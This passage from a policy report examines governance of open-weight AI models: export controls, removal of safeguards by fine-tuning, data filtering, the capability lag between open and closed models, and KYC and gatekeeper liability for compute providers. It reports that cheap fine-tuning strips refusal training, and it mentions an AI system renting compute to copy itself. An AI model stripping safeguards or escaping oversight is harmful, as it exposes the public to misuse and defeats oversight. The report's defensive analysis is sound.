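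Branger and Quirion also found in their review that border adjustments, which charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, lowered the average leakage rate from 14% to 6%. The November 2026 rule is loosely similar because it applies to American chips abroad, so a Malaysian operator cannot win Chinese customers simply by being outside the United States. Heim and Egan's concern about American operators handing their data centers to foreign owners also matters less, since the rule would still cover the chips.

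Carbon leakage also happens through fuel prices. When some countries burn less oil, its price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if a data center in Malaysia drops a Chinese customer, it will try to rent the same chips to someone else, perhaps at a lower price. This suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but the world's total AI computing power stays the same.

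## What control remains once model weights are published?

A model API provider can monitor customers and cut them off only because every request passes through computers it controls. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own chips, and the developer may never find out. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication ends the developer's control permanently.

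Some controls do survive, mostly in other companies' hands:

| Control | What is left after publication |
|---|---|
| Monitoring requests | Nothing for private copies, but companies that host the model can monitor their own customers |
| Banning accounts | A host can ban a customer, who can then run a private copy |
| Updating safeguards | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it |
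| Recalling the model | Nothing |
| Deciding whether to publish | Nothing for this model, only for the next one |
| Model-hosting sites | They can delete their own copies |
| Cloud services | They can stop offering the model |
| Businesses that use the model | Governments can restrict their use or make them disclose it |
| Hardware | Large services still need thousands of chips, but a private copy needs only a few |

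### Before release

A company controls every copy of a model's weights only until it publishes them. Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 a better coding agent, but the model also became very good at finding security flaws. Because of this risk, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights in 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but it does not limit what people can do with the weights once they are published.

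Testing an open model is harder than testing a closed one because the developer has to consider what other people could turn it into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers give auditors full access to the weights and that, before release, they try to remove their own safeguards and measure the most dangerous abilities that result. Few developers report such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release.

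### Can safeguards survive modification?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. According to a congressional report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), modifying Z.ai's newest open model cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

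Some models have few safeguards to remove. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, did not stop it from helping develop cyber exploits.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable, but their defenses tend to do worse when someone else tests them. They often report that a defense survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) cites evidence that the best defenses last only several hundred steps in outside tests.

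A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they first filtered the training data to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list picked out suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

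The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the subject that had been removed and showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defenses tested held up when an attacker both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model.

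Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They found that the filtered model's advantage could largely disappear with little effort, and they argue that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. The filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one on new questions (54% against 60%), but with only three runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

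Filtering may still help against people who don't have the missing information, since in both studies the researchers had to supply it during fine-tuning. It is probably less useful against cyberattacks. A developer can leave specialized virology out of the training data and still produce a good coding assistant, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has much of the knowledge it needs to exploit them.

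Developers also have to filter data before training. A developer that discovers a danger in a published model can filter the data for the next one, but the published model will stay in circulation.

### One server or thousands?

Most people get open models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). These sites can remove a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined attacker can still use any copy that survives.

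Anyone who finds a copy also needs hardware to run it. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in 4 bits:

- Total size: 1 trillion × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits
- Size in bytes, at 8 bits per byte: 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB
- Memory in a server with eight 80 GB chips: 640 GB

The model fits on one server, with 140 GB left for the text it is processing. Real open models are similar in size. SecureWorld's *Alert* puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion.

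| Model | Memory needed at 4 bits per parameter | Memory left on the server |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 268 GB |
| One-trillion-parameter example | 500 GB | 140 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 550 GB | 90 GB |

Storing parameters in 4 bits can make a model slightly less accurate, but usually not enough to matter to someone who wants to misuse it.

Eight H100 chips are far too few to attract attention under rules designed to find training runs. At 40% utilization, they would take about 99 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. They would also use only about 1% of the computing power that the November 2026 chip rule allows without a license. The server would cost $40 an hour to rent at $5 per chip-hour. It would look like thousands of others to the cloud operator.

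Serving the public takes much more hardware. If 10 million people each send ten requests a day, and each request and its answer total 2,000 tokens, the service has to process 200 billion tokens a day, or about 2.3 million per second. If one eight-chip server can process 5,000 tokens per second, that takes about 460 servers, or 3,700 chips, and more at busy times.

A few companies already provide open models on a far larger scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is 200 times as many as the service in the example. Fireworks and similar companies are model API providers, so a government can require them to monitor customers or withdraw a model even though they did not train it.

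Ansari cites an argument that capable open models make governing AI through a few large clouds partly obsolete. The argument holds for a hacker running a model on one server, but much less for a popular chatbot, whose operator cannot easily hide the thousands of chips that run it.

Cyberattacks are a difficult case because they can do great damage without many chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

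AISI also tested open models on a simulated attack against a company network. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so cost would not prevent someone from trying many times. The model stalled around step 11 of 32, and the simulation had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

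### How far behind are open models?

Open models are now months behind closed ones. If they were several years behind, publication would mostly release abilities that society had already learned to handle. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

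The lag on any one day depends partly on when developers release their models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days of lag built up afterward, while no successor had been released. The measure also leaves out closed models that developers use internally before release, so the gap between open models and the best models in existence is larger.

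AISI reported in July that open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In October, Barry put the lag near the top of that range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
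| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores behind Barry's estimate come from only a few tests.

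Individual tests can give a much more alarming picture, but strong results for one open model do not mean that all the leading ones are equally dangerous. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an April model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. But when the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading open model, it did not achieve the most severe type of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

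The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. At the current pace, they have three to seven months, but many organizations take longer than that to replace old software.

### Reasons to publish weights

Researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a system that may process text in several hidden steps, possibly using more than one language model. An outside researcher who gets a strange answer cannot tell which step caused it. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this access. Rosati and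 colleagues could challenge the filtering result only because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models.

Private copies also protect confidential data. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 14% higher than the open model GLM-5.1 but cost 5.5 times as much to run. A hospital might reasonably choose either, but would have more reason to choose the open model if privacy law made it difficult to send records to an outside provider.

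Lower prices put pressure on companies that sell closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that there is less evidence about how much open models benefit the economy as a whole.

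Customers with their own copy are also protected if a provider or government cuts off access. When the Commerce Department's order shut down Claude Fable in June 2026, customers could do nothing to keep using it. Nobody could have shut down an open model this way. But this protection covers only the version a customer already has. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

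Running a model on its own server gives a company privacy and protection against being cut off by a provider, but the same independence makes misuse hard to stop. The company also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organizations running the model themselves have to manage access, keep logs and monitor its use. Some organizations, such as banks, may do this well, but criminals have no reason to do it.

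### Chinese models in American products

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes their three main examples:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
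|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | It has deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run |
| Anysphere | It built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI |

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers, so their use of the models would not appear in sales figures. Download counts give a better idea of the scale of such use, although one download can supply millions of customers or none. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the previous year.

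The chairmen compare these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that a model can be even harder to trace, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only after an independent developer identified it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to replacement. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But the models themselves may still behave badly. Researchers have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics.

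According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen's main recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and having the government test them systematically. They also include an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product) and a program to develop American open models.

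These measures would reduce dependence on China more than they would prevent misuse. A ban on federal contractors using GLM-5.3 would not affect a hacker with a private copy. American open models would give companies alternatives, but the developers of those models could not recall them either. The bill of materials would help with both problems, since a company that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model has to know which of its products use that model.

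### Monitoring, disclosure and European law

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence to justify limits on the models then available, and advised officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew. The short-lived export control on model weights similarly exempted published weights.

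The gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably since then. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. American policy has become more hostile to Chinese open models, but not to open models in general. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the United States was combining limits on government purchases with defenses against distillation and support for American open models.

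A month later, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without imposing restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the idea had. Disclosure could influence well-known companies that worry about their reputations, but they would first have to find out which models their suppliers use.

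The European Union distinguishes between models by risk, not by country of origin. Providers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents, just as providers of closed models must. Incident reporting is much harder for open-model providers because they cannot see how people use private copies.

If the EU's AI Office asked for a recall, an open-weight provider could remove the download from its website and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it could not retrieve the copies people already have. For these models, the duties to test and reduce risks before publication are more useful than the power to order a recall.

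## When should cloud and chip companies be made to police their customers?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government that wants to limit misuse has to work through other companies, such as the sites that distribute the model and the cloud operators that run it. Rules on chips and closed models also often depend on companies refusing or reporting customers. Companies rarely want to do this, because they earn as much from dishonest customers as from honest ones.

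The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman named this kind of duty "gatekeeper liability". *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines it as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. For example, an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts can stop a fraud that someone else planned.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel gatekeeping:

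1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. Private companies have little or no incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, since a company that polices its customers may damage its relations with all of them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) sets a similarly strict standard, arguing that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would, which is hard to show.

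A gatekeeper can play several roles. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a name on a list. A chaperone knows its clients well and influences what they do. Chip sellers are mostly bouncers because they deal with a buyer once. A model API provider comes closest to a chaperone because it can read every request.

### How liability can hurt honest customers

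Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, argues that making internet companies pay for all the harm their customers cause, a form of strict liability, would lead them to police customers too aggressively. A company would bear the full loss from accepting a bad customer but only a small part of the loss from refusing a good one.

Suppose a customer's project is worth $5 million in total, of which the cloud operator keeps $500,000 as profit. The project has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm:

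- Expected harm: 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million
- Society's expected gain from accepting the customer: $5 million − $2 million = $3 million
- Operator's expected loss under strict liability: $2 million − $500,000 = $1.5 million

The operator would refuse a project that society should want. It could accept if the customer paid at least $1.5 million more, but Hamdani points out that poor information, negotiation costs and legal obstacles often prevent such bargains. In April 2000, the band Metallica sued Yale University because its students were using the music-sharing service Napster, and Yale promptly blocked the service, which mostly hurt the students.

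Strict liability can also raise prices for everyone. Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) examines the tradeoff between giving gatekeepers a reason to police their clients and damaging the markets in which they work. Huang explains in a dissertation that if gatekeepers cannot tell good clients from bad ones, higher prices drive the good ones away.

For example, suppose an operator has 98 honest customers and two dishonest ones, and expects each dishonest customer to cost it $10 million in liability. It spreads the cost equally because it does not know who they are:

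| Customers | Surcharge per customer | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 98 honest, 2 dishonest | $200,000 | 49 honest customers, who would pay at most $150,000 |
| 49 honest, 2 dishonest | About $392,000 | The other 49 honest customers, who would pay at most $350,000 |
| 2 dishonest | $10 million | Nobody honest is left |

Even imperfect screening could prevent this. If the operator spent $20,000 checking each customer and caught one of the two dishonest ones, the surcharge would fall to about $121,000, including the cost of the checks, and all the honest customers would stay.

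### Choosing a standard

Hamdani's 2002 article compares strict liability with three alternatives:

| Standard | When is the company liable for a customer's misconduct? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Always | The company refuses too many honest customers |
| Negligence | When a court finds that it took too little care | The company may be overcautious until courts settle what is enough |
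| Monitoring rule | When it failed to make the checks the law prescribes | The prescribed checks may become outdated |
| Knowledge | When it knew about the misconduct and did nothing | The company is better off not looking |

A monitoring rule can also penalize a company for missing a check when nobody is harmed. A shop that sells alcohol without asking for identification may owe a penalty even if the customer turns out to be an adult. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require companies to check customers' identities, work in much the same way.

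Hamdani thinks that prescribed checks give companies more certainty while technology is changing quickly, but that courts can update a negligence standard more easily. AI regulators have to deal with both uncertainty for companies and rules that go out of date. The law could specify identity checks for large customers in detail, because the methods for proving who owns a company change slowly, and leave courts to decide under a negligence standard whether a company's misuse classifiers are adequate.

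Hamdani recommends using a knowledge standard only with a monitoring rule, so that a company cannot escape liability by staying ignorant. The November 2026 chip rule roughly matches this advice, since it combines a knowledge test with a duty to investigate.

Another possibility is strict liability with smaller penalties, but Hamdani shows that this can work only if the company loses revenue each time it turns away business. A web host paid a flat fee loses nothing by deleting one suspicious photograph, so even a tiny penalty makes deletion worthwhile. Cloud operators and API providers often charge by use, so they lose revenue when they refuse a customer.

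In the earlier example, the operator keeps a tenth of the project's value. If it were liable for a tenth of the harm, its expected liability would be $200,000, less than its $500,000 profit, and it would accept the customer. If the chance of harm were 10% instead of 2%, its expected liability would be $1 million, and it would rightly refuse. But to set liability this way, a regulator would need to know roughly what share of the value each operator keeps.

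### Which companies meet the conditions?

Each layer meets some of Kraakman's conditions and fails others:

| Condition | Chip seller | Cloud operator | Model API provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalties do not deter | Met for smugglers who use shell companies | Met for customers abroad or behind fronts | Met for people with false accounts |
| Private incentives are weak | Met | Mostly met | Not met for distillation, but met for many harms to outsiders |
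| Prevention is reliable | Fails after delivery | Met for large training runs if the rule covers every large operator | Fails if an open-weight model can do the job |
| Detection is affordable | Met for large first sales | Met for identity and size, but fails for purpose | Met for repeated patterns, but often fails for purpose |

**Chip sellers** cannot reliably screen buyers, because a convincing shell company can pass their checks and then resell the chips. Still, Nvidia has few close competitors, so a buyer it refuses has limited alternatives, and questioning someone who wants $120 million of chips costs little compared with the sale. A duty to check large buyers is therefore reasonable, but liability for everything that later happens to a chip would punish sellers for events they cannot control.

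Cloud operators fall short of Kraakman's test mainly on detection, because they normally cannot see what a customer is trying to build. A duty to identify anyone renting 10,000 chips therefore meets the test much better than a duty to stop anyone from training a model for cyberattacks. Cloud operators are also unreliable gatekeepers for small jobs, because a customer they refuse can use a private server instead.

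**API providers** fail on reliability too, because customers they ban can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model. Internet law has faced a similar problem. According to Zittrain, Grokster's loss in a 2005 US Supreme Court copyright case had no practical effect on people's use of file-sharing software like Grokster's. Later file-sharing systems often had no central service for a court to shut down.

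Providers already have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, so the law may not need to compel them. Legal duties are more useful when the harm falls on someone else, such as a bank whose systems are attacked by a provider's customer. When a provider offers a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, it can also reliably control who gets that ability, though perhaps only for the three to seven months that open models lag behind.

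Penalizing the customer may be enough when it is a large, well-known company. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, find that a platform need not be liable if the firms using it can pay for all the harm they cause and the law makes them pay. If the firms cannot pay, making the platform liable for the remaining harm encourages it to raise its prices and audit the firms. This supports focusing checks on shell companies and other customers without assets that courts could seize. Even a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, so oversight through its cloud provider could still help.

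### A KYC scheme for cloud operators

Egan and Heim (2023) propose a more limited form of gatekeeping in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would require American cloud operators to check customers who use enough computing power to develop frontier models.

The scheme has four parts:

1. The government and industry set a threshold, measured in total computing operations, and revise it as training becomes more efficient.
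2. Operators verify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report those that match "high-risk" profiles supplied by the government.
3. The Commerce Department builds the staff and expertise to run and enforce the scheme.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt consistent standards.

The government could also require operators to deny access to particular customers, such as companies on the Entity List. Operators would not have to decide alone what counts as a security threat, so detection would take less work and they would have less discretion. Egan and Heim also suggest guidance on antitrust law, so that operators know what customer information they may share with each other.

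One unusual reason given for verifying identities is that an AI system might try to rent computing power to run copies of itself. This would be harder if operators served only legitimate legal entities, though the system could still persuade a person or a company to open an account.

The scheme covers training and leaves inference for later, so it would do little about a hacker running a trained model on one server.

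### Four jobs for cloud operators

Heim and colleagues later divided the operator's responsibilities into four roles:

| Role | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its systems and customers' models | Stops a hacker from stealing model weights |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on use | Helps investigators trace a harmful project to its owner |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | Compares a developer's reported training compute with its bill |
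| Enforcer | Limits or stops access | Refuses to run an unlicensed model, if the law requires a license |

They treat reporting to the government as separate from keeping records. An operator can keep records for years and hand them over only when an investigator has a lawful reason to ask.

Only the enforcer withholds cooperation in the way Kraakman described. The other roles are useful even if enforcement is unreliable, and mistakes in them do less harm. For example, an operator that mistakenly records an innocent customer's chip-hours intrudes slightly on its privacy, whereas cutting that customer off could ruin its business.

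Other industries already combine several of these roles. Airlines, for instance, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to some people. But verifying a company can be harder than verifying a passenger, because a cloud operator may have to trace the company's owners through several countries, while an airline can compare a face with a passport photograph.

### A Chinese buyer as gatekeeper

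In January 2026, BIS gave Chinese chip buyers a part in enforcing American export controls. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS previously reviewed license applications for these exports with a presumption of denial. If the exporter meets certain conditions, BIS now reviews the application case by case.

Several conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely:

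- The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures are meant to keep out military users, companies on the Entity List and certain other prohibited parties.
- It must list the intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on them.
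- It must also verify that they will not transfer the resulting model weights to users whom the license application did not disclose, or without permission from BIS.

The last condition extends a chip license to models trained on the chips. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download them. The rule does not mention open-weight models, so BIS may not have intended this.

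The KYC condition in the rule's binding text is weaker than BIS's introduction to the rule, which says that the buyer "will employ rigorous" KYC procedures. The binding text requires only that the exporter obtain a description of the buyer's procedures and submit it. A buyer could satisfy this condition by honestly describing a weak procedure, although BIS could then refuse the license.

No independent party has to check how the buyer screens its customers. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment, but only to confirm the chips' technical specifications. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected about 100 more license applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate presumably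 covers filling in the form, not investigating customers.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators in other industries require companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and to pressure or punish third parties that break the rules. The January rule, by contrast, does not require the exporter to obtain a right to inspect the buyer's data center.

The buyer is therefore a weak gatekeeper. A Chinese cloud company can refuse a customer, but it may have little wish to turn away its own country's military on behalf of the United States, and it could face trouble at home if it did. Its main reason to comply is that BIS could block it from getting more chips. The exporter is easier for American courts to punish, but it depends heavily on what the buyer tells it.

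### What banks' reports show

Banks are the usual model for know-your-customer rules, and an industry-wide duty to report can produce a very large number of reports. American banks and other financial companies must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day.

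Most reports do not lead investigators to contact the bank. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks in 2018. The banks had examined about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

That understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without telling the bank. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. That figure does not show how many crimes the reports helped to solve.

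The same GAO study looked at costs in 11 banks. Complying with the anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest banks about 2% of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1%. Small cloud operators would probably also spend a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance than large ones.

The economist Előd Takáts has modeled why banks might report too many transactions. Investigators use reports to choose their targets, and banks face fines if they fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious. Takáts calls this "crying wolf", because the useful reports become harder to pick out.

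A bank saves money by filing a report if *pF* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a fine for staying silent, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of the report. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $1 million, the bank will report any transaction with more than a 0.01% chance of leading to a fine. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A $900 fee would raise the cost to $1,000 and the cutoff to 0.1%.

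Cloud operators would file far fewer reports if they covered only customers large enough to train a frontier model. API providers could easily file more reports than anyone could read. The first filter in Anthropic's search for security incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts, twice as many items as American financial companies report in a year. API providers should therefore report confirmed incidents or networks of accounts rather than every suspicious prompt.

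Banks may also drop whole groups of customers to avoid penalties, a practice called de-risking. Huang gives the example of banks that left Caribbean countries instead of staying to win more business there. He also describes banks tightening their checks to send risky customers to competitors, which then tighten theirs in response. A cloud operator might similarly refuse every startup with Chinese founders, even those the ownership rules allow it to serve.

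### Immunity until someone complains

Internet companies have had much lighter duties than banks. In a 1995 case, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages, partly because it screened them. CompuServe, which a court believed did not screen what users uploaded, had won a similar case in 1991. Together, the decisions made it legally safer for online services not to screen what their users posted.

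Since Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, online services have been protected from most liability for what their users post, and they no longer risk that liability by trying to remove harmful material. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) contrasts this with the European Union's notice-and-takedown system, under which a host can lose its protection if it learns of illegal material and does not act quickly. American copyright law works in a similar way.

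A notice system works well when outsiders can see the problem. A record company can find its song on a website and send the address to the host. A hosting site could handle stolen model weights the same way. But outsiders usually can't see a secret training run inside a data center, and Australia's government did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it. Even a correct notice may arrive after people have copied the weights.

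Section 230 may not protect an API provider, since its own model writes the answers. Broad immunity would give providers little legal reason to look for misuse that does not hurt their business. A better approach might protect a provider that makes the required checks and acts on what it finds, but not one that ignores clear evidence.

### Privacy, searches and wrongful refusal

Laidlaw criticizes traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people gatekeepers affect mainly as possible wrongdoers and giving little attention to their rights. A gatekeeper company also lacks the public duties of a police force or regulator.

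The simplest safeguard for privacy is to collect less information. Egan and Heim's threshold, for example, needs only billing data. A rule could also limit how long companies keep identity documents and require the government to justify requests for them. This approach would protect most customers, because few would reach the threshold, but it would work less well for API providers, whose evidence of misuse is often in the prompts.

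If a US law ordered API providers to read every customer's prompts, courts could treat the providers as the government's agents and apply the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The amendment normally does not apply to a company that examines its own systems for its own reasons. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests as reasonable.

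Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem. Online companies must report such material when they learn of it, but they are explicitly not required to search for it. An AI law could similarly require providers to report serious misuse that they discover, and require investigators to get a warrant for other private content. However, providers that do not search for misuse may find little to report.

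Rules that require only business records are easier to defend in court. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by their bank. It limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a phone's location history. Chip-hour totals look more like bank records than location history, but a detailed log of a person's chatbot requests might not.

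Customers who lose access by mistake need to know what happened and have a way to challenge it. Hamdani suggests requiring internet companies to notify users immediately when they remove material, partly because a user may be able to prove that it was legal. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online hosts to explain their decisions to users and requiring larger platforms to handle complaints.

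A full explanation can also help the guilty, since a distiller that learns which payment pattern revealed its accounts will change that pattern. Banks face the same problem and are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. An AI company could give the customer a general reason and show the detailed evidence to an independent reviewer, who could order the company to restore the account.

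Cloud operators can take the milder step of limiting a customer they have doubts about to a few hundred chips while they investigate. That is enough to keep most businesses running but too few to finish a frontier training run.
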